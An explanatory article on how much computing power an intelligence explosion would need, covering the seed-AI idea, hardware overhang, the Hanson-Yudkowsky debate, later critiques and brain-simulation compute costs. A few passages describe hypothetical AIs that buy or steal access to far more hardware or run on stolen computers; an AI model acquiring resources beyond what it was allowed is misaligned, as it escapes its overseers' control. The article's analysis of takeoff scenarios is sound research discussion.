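# Could self-improving AI start on ordinary hardware? The debate over how much computing power an intelligence explosion needs

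## What the question means and how computing power is counted

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then does the same. Some writers expect this process to accelerate until years of AI progress take months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. People have long disagreed about how much computing power this would take. One camp thinks that only the right program is missing, and that whoever finds it could run it on a shop-bought computer. The other thinks that AI improves only through large, expensive computations, and that a self-improving AI would need them as much as human researchers do.

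### Where the idea comes from

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could design better ones still, and people would soon fall far behind. The argument leaves open how much better each machine would be, how long each round would take and what equipment it would use up, and most of the later disagreement is about these questions. Good seems to have pictured something large, since he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

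The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "technological singularity" for the hypothetical point at which technological growth accelerates beyond human control, usually through an intelligence explosion. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that it was probably foolish to expect a human-level machine before computers matched the brain in raw power. Because the software would be hard to write, he expected it to arrive when computers were already well beyond that level. If he was right about the order of events, far more hardware would exist by then than the software needed, a situation that later writers call a hardware overhang. Vinge also mentioned the farfetched possibility that a weaker computer might run a human-equivalent mind if its builders accepted that it would think slowly.

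The idea of a program that improves itself on whatever machine it runs on owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who coined the term "seed AI". In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture. It makes itself more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches either "the limits of available hardware" or enough intelligence to build new infrastructure quickly with nanotechnology. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, adds that such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence.

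Rewriting source code takes almost no computing power. But the abilities of present-day AI systems are stored mostly in billions of numbers set by a long training process, and making a better system usually means running some of that process again. So a round of self-improvement now takes much more computing power than it seemed to need in 1999, at least for current kinds of systems.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the argument its current form in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They distinguish advances in hardware from advances in software, which they define as data, algorithms, code and ways of working. New chips and buildings take years, while a better AI system can go back to work on AI research almost at once. They are therefore mainly concerned with a software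 intelligence explosion, driven by better software alone while the stock of hardware stays the same.

### Units of computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and is a unit of computing work. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. A machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s finishes a job of 10¹⁸ FLOP in ten thousand seconds, or a little under three hours.

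A chip works faster when its numbers carry fewer digits, so its speed rating depends on the precision used. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the GeForce RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, at 104.8 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second for the same card, thirty-two times as many. NVIDIA's figure is a peak for 4-bit arithmetic on the card's matrix units, while TechPowerUp's is for its general-purpose cores. For 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the usual measure for training, a fair figure for this card is about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

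Memory is often a harder limit than speed. A neural network consists largely of numbers called parameters, which should all fit in the memory attached to the chip if the network is to run at a useful speed. A hypothetical language model of ordinary size might have 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 60 gigabytes (GB), but the RTX 5090 has only 32 GB. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces the total to 15 GB, so the model fits, with some loss of quality. A slow chip only makes the model take longer, but a model too big for the memory may not run at all, or may run very slowly from slower storage.

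Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory, which is 1.79 terabytes per second on this card. A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, and the chip has to read every parameter of a plain ("dense") network once for each token. Reading 15 GB takes about 8 milliseconds, so the card can write at most about 120 tokens per second in a single stream. Each token requires roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, or 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in total. If arithmetic were the only limit, the card could write more than 3,000 tokens per second, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle while it waits for the parameters to be read. Writing several texts at once uses some of the idle capacity, because each read then serves all of them.

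AI developers use computing power in three ways. Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, which for a dense network is about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Experimental compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas outside the final training run.

### How large the machines are

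The research organisation Epoch AI measures the computing power of data centres in H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory and a speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Machine | Memory | Peak speed (16-bit) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about 0.2 |
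| One server with eight H100 chips | 640 GB | about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8 |
| One of the largest data centres | tens of millions of GB | about 10²¹ FLOP/s | about 1 million |

The last row is a round number. Epoch AI put the largest site it had observed by May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, at 760,000 H100-equivalents, and projected 1.1 million for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 from July. The record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any figure here will soon be out of date. The ranking also depends on the measure. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page described Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, while its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2. These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements.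 The owner of a site this size can also split it among many jobs and customers instead of using it all for one training run.

Ordinary hardware here means a home computer with one consumer graphics card or, at a stretch, a single eight-chip server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The server is about forty times as fast as the card, and the data centre is about five million times as fast as the card.

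### What "starting on ordinary hardware" can mean

People who say that self-improvement could start at home may mean that a home computer could run a system able to do AI research, that it could train such a system from scratch, or that it could carry out the experiments needed to improve one. These tasks require very different amounts of computing power.

Running a model takes the least computing power. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model above were as good as an expert AI researcher. Chan and colleagues estimate, from the output of AI agents on a set of research tasks, that one researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens, give or take a factor of ten. A card that writes 120 tokens per second around the clock produces about ten million tokens a day, so it could do the work of about twenty researchers, or somewhere between two and two hundred. But nobody knows how small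 a model could be and still match an expert researcher.

The same card could not practically train the same model. Developers have trained models of about this size on 15 trillion tokens or more, which takes at least 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At its peak speed the card would need about 430 years. It would also run out of memory immediately, since a standard training set-up stores around 16 bytes for every parameter, or 480 GB in this case. The eight-chip server could just about hold that, and at peak speed would finish in eleven years. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of peak speed, so both times would be two to three times as long in practice.

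The owner of the card does not have to train a model from scratch. Several developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A self-improvement process that began from one of these would in one sense begin at home, but a data centre would already have done the computationally intensive training. Two people can therefore agree on all these facts and still seem to disagree about whether self-improving AI could start at home, because one counts the original training and the other does not.

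Experiments fall in between, and how practical they are on a home machine depends on their size. Training a toy model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the card could do in under two hours at peak speed, or more realistically in an evening. Increasing both numbers thirtyfold, which still gives a small model by current standards, takes 900 times as much computation. Testing one idea once would then take the card two months at peak speed, and the server about a day and a half.

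This matters a great deal if ideas work differently at different scales. Chan and colleagues point to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which yields large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small ones when it uses little. A researcher with one graphics card might have tried it and given up on it. But researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and more research might make those extrapolations better. Chan and colleagues consider the question unsettled because there is too little data.

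A machine can also be powerful enough for experiments but too small to run the finished model. The graphics card can train toy networks, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even at 4 bits each, and only the server could hold it. Some improvements require no training. Better instructions, search procedures and software tools can improve a finished model's performance, and testing them takes only inference compute. If self-improvement could get far through such changes alone, the home machine would look much more promising than it does from the training figures.

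### Small hardware and fixed hardware

Fixed hardware is a stock of hardware that does not grow while the software improves. It can be any size, from a home computer that nobody upgrades to a site with a million chips. Yudkowsky's seed AI also runs on fixed hardware, because it stops improving at the limits of the hardware available. Its definition does not specify how much hardware that is.

Most research since 2025 is about whether software progress could accelerate with a large existing stock of computing power. Chan and colleagues hold computing power roughly constant at the level of a leading AI company. They calculate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level systems need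 no more computing power to run than today's. The 20 million figure is a million times the hypothetical staff of twenty on the home computer.

Showing that an intelligence explosion could start in a data centre therefore gives little reason to think one could start on a home computer. Leading AI companies already give thousands of human researchers enormous amounts of computing for experiments, and AI progress, though fast, has not exploded. Anyone who expects twenty automated researchers with one graphics card to do better needs to explain what they would have that the companies lack. The natural answer is that they would be better researchers. Chan and colleagues concede that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, and a program far cleverer than any human might find methods that need few experiments. The argument that software is the true limit depends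 on this possibility.

A negative answer for large data centres is easier to apply to ordinary hardware than a positive one. If software progress stalled in a million-chip data centre because researchers could not run enough experiments, the same methods would presumably stall sooner on a single card. Only a method that relied much less on experiments could avoid this.

The two questions are also connected through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Each doubling of efficiency halves the compute required, so closing a five-million-fold gap would take about 22 doublings. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for software alone. At that rate, 22 doublings would take a little over eight years, or less if automated researchers sped up progress. It is far from clear that efficiency can improve that much, or that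 the gains would carry over to small machines. Even if both happened, the home computer would be using the products of an intelligence explosion that had started in a data centre.

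## Arguments from theory: is software or hardware the limit?

Nobody has yet set off an intelligence explosion on a home computer, so the belief that somebody could rests on argument. It needs four premises:

1. Some program exists that does AI research at least as well as a good human researcher and runs on ordinary hardware.
2. People can find that program, or a weaker one that gets there by improving itself.
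3. Each improvement helps enough with the next that progress does not peter out.
4. The program can tell good changes from bad ones without large experiments.

Writers who think software is the limit have mostly defended the first three. The need for experiments got less attention when people still pictured AI as code that a clever programmer writes, but it now looks like the weakest point.

### Returns on self-improvement

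In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast his 1999 idea of a seed AI as a question about investment, asking how much an AI gets back when it spends some of its thinking on improving how it thinks. To describe this return, he borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

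The pessimistic case is that returns grow only as the logarithm of effort, since on many computing problems each equal step in performance takes several times as much work as the one before. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work would then gain about 6.908 units. If it added those to its effort and tried again, it would gain 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

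He thinks the history of our species counts against it. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans. John von Neumann, reputedly the cleverest scientist of his day, did not have a brain twice the normal size. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to make their neurons faster or their brain circuitry better, but an AI could do the equivalent.

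Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from language and shared knowledge, though, and a species gains those only once. Yudkowsky discusses this objection and replies that a species as young as humans has probably not already made nearly all such gains. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed him on it in a conversation in late 2021. Ngo had found the comparison with human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the details, which suggested that a sharp cultural shift explained part of the human lead. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages, in particular that you could "just run more and more of it". Running more takes more hardware, so this answer works for the owner of a data centre but not for somebody with one graphics card.

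His best argument that people could find the right program is also about evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so the search method does not have to be very clever. It did need an enormous number of trials, which an estimate Yudkowsky cites puts at 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers are far cleverer than natural selection but look at far fewer designs. An AI might fall in between, less insightful than a computer scientist but much quicker, and able to use each improvement in its next search. A fairly modest program could therefore plausibly start improving itself. But a less clever program has to try more designs, which takes computing power, so a program on a smaller machine has to be cleverer from the beginning.

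### How small a computer Yudkowsky had in mind

The phrase people remember, "a brain in a box in a basement", comes from Yudkowsky's long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which they and colleagues published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase from someone else to describe how he usually pictured events. In his scenario, an ordinary AI programming team of the time has some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and goes down to its basement to build an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and dates it to the pair's 2008 blog debate, though it may come from their in-person debate in 2011. The passage does not specify a computer, but readers have inferred a small one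 from the basement.

The most specific estimate is that a home computer from 1995 could run artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as a person at most mental work). *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong post, attributes this estimate to Yudkowsky in a paraphrase, citing his conversation with Ngo. A home computer of that year managed some tens of millions of operations per second, so it was about as many times slower than an RTX 5090 as that card is slower than the largest data centres. The estimate is for the best program that could exist, which people might never find, or might find long after a less efficient one that needs a data centre.

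In 2013 he was more guarded. He called it pointless to predict AI from the growth of computing power, because better algorithms keep changing what a given machine can do, and concluded that "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed". His middle guess defined the threshold by ability rather than hardware. The AI would have to be much better than an improved compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions), but well short of a von Neumann running fast and in many parallel copies. In his explosion scenario, the AI either rewrites its own software or buys or steals access to "orders of magnitude more hardware on clustered servers". In a footnote he worries about a promising AI that takes off only when some careless group runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. So in his most careful treatment of the subject, the explosion could begin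 on a small machine and then spread, or it could need a large one from the start.

### Why late software would make an explosion sharper

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers the timing of an intelligence explosion. It starts from an argument that several well-known forecasters had made versions of. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of the talk he and Shulman gave, lays out the steps: human-level computers become cheap by about 2040, cheap computers lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, which therefore arrives by 2070.

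They found the middle step doubtful. Computer hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Better hardware had helped in some fields, such as chess and computer vision, but better software often produced larger jumps. Sandberg thought this was because AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment takes time and the next one has to wait for its results.

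The rest of the argument concerns how much spare hardware exists when the first human-level program appears. If hardware was the limit, researchers get the program as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. Because that machine is close to the largest they can afford, they have little hardware left to run more copies, and further growth can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software was the limit, computers became powerful enough years earlier and kept improving while researchers lacked the necessary idea. When someone finds it, there is already more hardware than the program needs (a "hardware overhang"), so researchers can immediately run many copies, run the program faster, or run a larger version.

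So an explosion should be gradual if it comes early and sudden if it comes late. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual. If he was right, pessimism about software is a reason to expect less warning, although it is often taken as a reason to relax.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) made the overhang part of a general case for an intelligence explosion. An overhang requires only that hardware got ahead of software at some point, and it remains even if chips then stop improving. Muehlhauser and Salamon could therefore make their case without assuming that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue, or that hardware determines progress in software. Salamon (2011) had already listed the advantages a program would have in using an overhang, including that people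 can copy software and move it to faster machines.

A reader commenting on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* objected that copies of an AI would think alike and duplicate work, so that a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics. Giving the copies different tasks and training would help, though the training takes computing power.

Shulman and Sandberg's own explanation of the delay raises a bigger problem. If AI took decades because insights and experiments have to come in sequence, artificial researchers will have to wait for them too, however many there are. Thinking faster would shorten the wait, but extra hardware adds copies much more readily than speed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might give a thousand times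 as many copies, each more capable but thinking only four times as fast. An overhang could still produce a sharp jump in the amount of research, but the jump in progress would be smaller.

### What ten years of spare hardware would buy

Suppose the program arrives ten years after the first machine that could have run it. Sandberg's billionfold improvement over forty years is a factor of about 180 per decade. A more cautious assumption, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, gives a factor of 32. The table uses 32 and the machines described in the previous section, and assumes that everyone spends as much money as they did ten years earlier.

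| What one copy needs | On a home computer ten years later | In a data centre that cost as much as the largest one did |
|---|---|---|
| One graphics card | 32 copies | 160 million copies |
| One eight-chip server | about 0.8 of a copy | 4 million copies |
| The largest data centre | about 1/160,000 of a copy | 32 copies |

The ten-year delay multiplies every entry by 32, but the computing power one copy needs varies by a factor of five million. If a copy needs only a graphics card, the data centre could have run five million copies with no delay. If a copy needs the largest data centre, a home computer would still be far from able to run it after ten years. If it needs an eight-chip server, a home computer could run it after the delay at about four-fifths of its intended speed, provided the memory was large enough.

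The owner of the 32 copies could instead try to run one copy 32 times as fast, which would fit a year of thinking into about eleven days. But few programs can be divided across hardware well enough to speed up that much, and AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) points out that nobody knows how extra hardware would affect an AGI. Either choice would use the whole machine, leaving no computing power for experiments.

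Modern AI undermines one half of the 2010 argument. Shulman and Sandberg pictured a program that somebody writes and then runs, so a project at the limit of its hardware could run only one or a few copies. Developers now train a model first, and each token of training text takes about three times as much computing as each token the finished model writes. A data centre that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in a hundred days could then generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next hundred, or 450 billion a day, if it kept its chips equally busy. At 500,000 tokens per researcher per working day, that would match the output of 900,000 researchers, regardless of the model's size.

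So the training run now creates an overhang, and hardware-limited AI no longer has to start slowly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the premise that soon after AI can do AI research, there will be enough hardware to run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. All of that spare capacity is in data centres, and an overhang helps AI on a home computer only if the program is small.

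### A different kind of program

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalls that a decade or two earlier, people commonly discussed a small team whose system would go from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months on very little computing power. Most AI researchers stopped discussing this scenario once large neural networks began to work. Byrnes still expects something close to it, though from an undiscovered kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, not from language models. He guesses that once such a system showed real promise, it might be only zero to thirty person-years of research away from superintelligence. It would not need to improve itself to get there that fast, because human researchers would already have done the hard part.

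Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that a much better learning method exists. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, and developers train language models on over a hundred thousand times as many tokens. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that running a program comparable to the brain's would take no more than about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what one gaming graphics card provides. A commenter objected that graphics cards reach such speeds only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while the brain's signals are sparse. Byrnes also objects to basing estimates on simulating neurons, which he compares to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

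This is the most serious current argument for a start on small hardware, because it does not depend on language models shrinking. If he is right, the amount of computing that language models need is little evidence of how much intelligence requires. The weakness of his argument, as of every appeal to an undiscovered method, is that the success or failure of existing methods hardly counts for or against it. In practice, a card only just fast enough to run a brain-like program at human speed would also take years to give it a childhood's worth of experience, so a quick start would need a faster machine or a method that learns from less experience than a child does.

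### One insight or many pieces

Hanson objected in the debate that progress comes from accumulating a great many tools, methods and pieces of knowledge, most of which any one group has to get from others. In past accelerations, such as farming and industry, no small group drew far ahead of everyone else, because ideas spread and people traded. A program in a basement would be competing with the whole world's AI research with a tiny fraction of the resources. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* adds that an AI running on free laboratory equipment could devote all its time to improving itself, but laboratories do not have much equipment, and an AI running on stolen computers could probably spare no more than a tenth of them for basic research.

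Yudkowsky replied that ideas spread only where others can use them. Hominids advanced beyond chimpanzees because chimpanzees had no way to acquire hominid genes, and AIs of very different designs might be equally unable to use each other's improvements. Large enough returns would by themselves secure one group's lead, since a group that goes from insight to superintelligence in a week has nothing to fear from a rival two weeks behind. In 2013, however, he found Hanson's picture of many AIs advancing together more believable, because chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code.

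His best later evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 taught itself Go from the rules alone and beat earlier versions that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky pointed out at the time that one fairly simple method had done better than centuries of accumulated knowledge about the game. The program learned by playing millions of games against itself on Google's specialised chips.

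*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* judges that Hanson has had the better of the argument so far, because he put more weight on computing power and on what he called content, which is close to what is now called data, though it notes that he did not expect anything like deep learning. That verdict seems right about hardware. But Yudkowsky was right about simplicity, since the core of a program that trains a language model fits into a few hundred lines of code. Most of what the model can do comes from running those lines over a very large amount of text. A program with a simple core can therefore still need a large computer, whereas the basement picture assumed that a small one would be enough.

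### Complexity, experience and physical limits

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to the idea that the core is simple. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, their 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they get in understanding a natural system. They thought human intelligence was such a system, and that people would have to understand it before they could build human-level software.

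The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain's design cannot be that complicated, since the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only half of that concerns the brain. Yudkowsky used a similar argument against Hanson, noting that a person's genes take up less than a gigabyte. This is a good reply to the claim that the design must be vast, but it does not show that the finished mind is small or takes little computing to produce, because a genome produces a thinking adult only after years of growth and learning. Allen and Greaves also seem to have been wrong about the need for understanding, since developers built language models without a theory of intelligence, by spending heavily on computing instead.

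Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later worked on theories of the brain, told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that there would be no singularity. He said a computer able to design faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but computers can only get so big and so fast, and we would reach the same limits a little sooner. He added that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which take time, so writing better software would not be enough.

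The usual answer to the point about limits is that they may lie very far above human ability, and Hawkins gave no reason to think otherwise. This answer is weaker for a home computer. *Why AI may not foom* uses a simple model in which an AI's capability is the quality of its software multiplied by its hardware. If the hardware is fixed at a single card, better software has to make up the whole five-million-fold gap to a data centre. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that a young field of engineering finds improvements without trade-offs, but that these run out as the field matures. A seed AI on one card would have to reach superhuman ability before they ran out.

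Hawkins's remark about training has held up better than his remark about limits, at least for the kinds of AI built since. An AI could shorten its training by learning from recordings or sharing what its copies have learned, but some machine still has to do the processing.

### When computing power beats cleverness

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued from seventy years of AI research that methods that make use of ever more computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and general methods based on search and learning overtook them as computers got cheaper. If this pattern continues, researchers with large computers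 will outperform those with small ones, even when the latter have much better ideas.

The best reply is that Sutton was comparing two sorts of algorithm. Search and learning are algorithms too, people had to invent them, and some versions get far more out of a given machine than others. Nothing in his essay makes it less likely that somebody could find a learning method a thousand times as efficient, but the essay does give a reason to doubt that a small machine would keep an advantage from it. Once others learned how the method worked, anyone with a data centre could run it and get better results, unless it stopped benefiting from extra computing power. An AI on ordinary hardware would therefore have to keep the method secret or finish improving itself quickly.

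### Whether ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the premise that improvements will keep coming. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance. He also thinks that a hypothesis this dramatic needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied any.

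Defenders reply that AI research can increase its own supply of researchers in a way that human research does not. If a program can be made to run on half the computing power, its owner can run twice as many copies, whereas a discovery in physics does not double the number of physicists. Progress may therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. As for slow stages, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes there is a good chance that a shortage of computing power would not slow progress until late in the process.

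This answers anyone who thinks Thorstad showed that an explosion is impossible, but it does not show that one will happen. That depends on which of two quantities grows faster, which we can only learn by measuring them. Forethought also assumes the hardware of a large AI company. If the owner of a single card doubles the program's efficiency, they can run 40 artificial researchers instead of 20, but those researchers still have only one card on which to test their ideas.

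### How far argument can go

The 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090 can hold about 2 to the power of 256 billion combinations of program and data. Nobody can show that none of them would do AI research at a first-rate level. Mathematicians find it very hard to prove that even a precisely defined problem needs some minimum amount of computation, and "doing AI research" is far from precisely defined. None of the objections above rules out, in principle, that self-improving AI could start on small hardware.

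*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to find the line between computers that could run a dangerous AI and computers that could not. It describes a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, as almost certainly safe, and the ten fastest supercomputers as almost certainly unsafe. Those machines differ in speed by a factor of well over a trillion, so the question of where the line falls remains almost entirely open.

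In 2013, Yudkowsky tried to reason out the probability of an intelligence explosion. Researchers keep trying new combinations of cleverness and computing power, and none has yet set off an explosion, so he put the chance that the next one will at much less than 50 per cent. He put the chance that one of them will do so within some number of decades much higher, but didn't specify how many decades. The same reasoning would apply to both ordinary hardware and data centres. Judging which is the more likely starting point requires evidence about how much computing power intelligence needs, and when these arguments began, the only working example was the brain.

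## Brain simulations and the machines they needed

One way to investigate how much computing power a brain needs is to simulate brain tissue and see how large a machine it takes. Since about 2020, the biggest of these simulations have had nearly as many neurons as a human brain.

The amount of computation a simulation needs depends heavily on how much detail each neuron has. Most large simulations use integrate-and-fire neurons, in which incoming signals raise a voltage that slowly leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse, or spike, and resets. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron for each simulated millisecond. Modeling the flow of ions through the neuron's membrane as well raises the figure to between a few hundred and well over a thousand. Splitting the cell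 into compartments, so that its branches can behave differently from its body, multiplies the computation again.

### From a fly to a mouse

The fruit fly has the largest brain for which scientists have a complete wiring map. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a network of about 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons with 50 million connections. They took almost all the network's settings from the map and earlier experiments, and tuned only the strength of a single synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another.

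When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart. They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would trigger this movement, and tested the predictions by using light to activate the same cells in living flies. Ten of the eleven types the model picked triggered the movement, compared with four of the other 95. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern graphics chip can run a network of this size, so a home computer could simulate a fly's brain at this level of detail.

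One graphics card can simulate a network too large for its memory if the network's connections are random. NVIDIA describes work by James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who ran a model of a macaque monkey's visual cortex on one TITAN RTX card. The model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At 4 bytes each, the synapses' strengths would fill 97 GB, but the card has 24 GB. Knight and Nowotny therefore had the program regenerate a neuron's connections each time that neuron fired, instead of storing them. The card needed roughly eight minutes for each simulated second. Their method depends on the connections following a simple statistical rule. A simulation of learning would have to store the changed synapses, because learning changes them individually.

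A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex has about as many synapses but far more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo, the Allen Institute in Seattle and others simulated 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, dividing each neuron into many compartments. Dueweke, in the Allen Institute's announcement, puts Fugaku's speed at over 400 quadrillion (4 × 10¹⁷) operations per second. Each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute, according to the news summary *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

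Fugaku is about 25,000 times as fast as the TITAN RTX, yet it ran a more detailed network of similar size only about 15 times as fast. If the team used the whole machine, the extra detail multiplied the computation needed by about 1,600. Even so, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the run showed only that such a simulation was technically feasible, and that a biologically realistic model would take far more experimental data and model-building.

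The Blue Brain Project had earlier built a similarly detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues list its supercomputer at 0.8 trillion FLOP/s, which must be an error, since an ordinary gaming graphics card is faster.

### Networks the size of a human brain

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains most of a person's neurons. A Japanese team used the K computer to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion simple neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The human brain model in *BrainCog* (2022) is a hundredth of full size, with 0.86 billion neurons and 2.5 trillion synapses, and ran on a cluster of 18 computing nodes.

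In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu and colleagues simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. The simulation used 14,012 graphics chips with a combined peak speed of 1.26 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The network had fewer synapses than a human brain. Estimates of the brain's synapse count range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, with about 164 trillion in the neocortex, its outer layer, alone.

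JUPITER, a German supercomputer that performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, may soon simulate a network closer to the brain's real number of neurons. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team showed it could handle a network matching the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The test showed that the software scales, but the team had yet to run the full simulation. *Towards brain scale simulations using NEST GPU* (2025), a conference abstract with authors at the Jülich centre that houses JUPITER, lists the time needed to set up the network in memory as a difficulty at this size, in addition to simulation speed.

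### The cost per synapse

We can compare networks of different sizes by calculating the computation per synapse. We multiply the machine's peak speed by the number of seconds it needed to simulate one second, then divide by the number of synapses.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Peak speed of machine (FLOP/s) | Times slower than real time | FLOP per synapse per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
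| Macaque visual cortex, simple neurons | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 1.6 × 10¹³ | about 480 | about 320,000 |
| Digital Twin Brain, simple neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1.26 × 10¹⁷ | 65–119 | 170,000–310,000 |
| Human-sized cerebellum, simple neurons | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 578 | about 1.2 million |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | 9 million | 26 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | up to 32 | up to about 500 million |

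The figures in the first two rows are surprisingly close, given that one network has 2,000 times as many synapses as the other. Simulating the cerebellum takes more computation per synapse, partly because its neurons have so few synapses each that the neurons themselves account for more of the computation.

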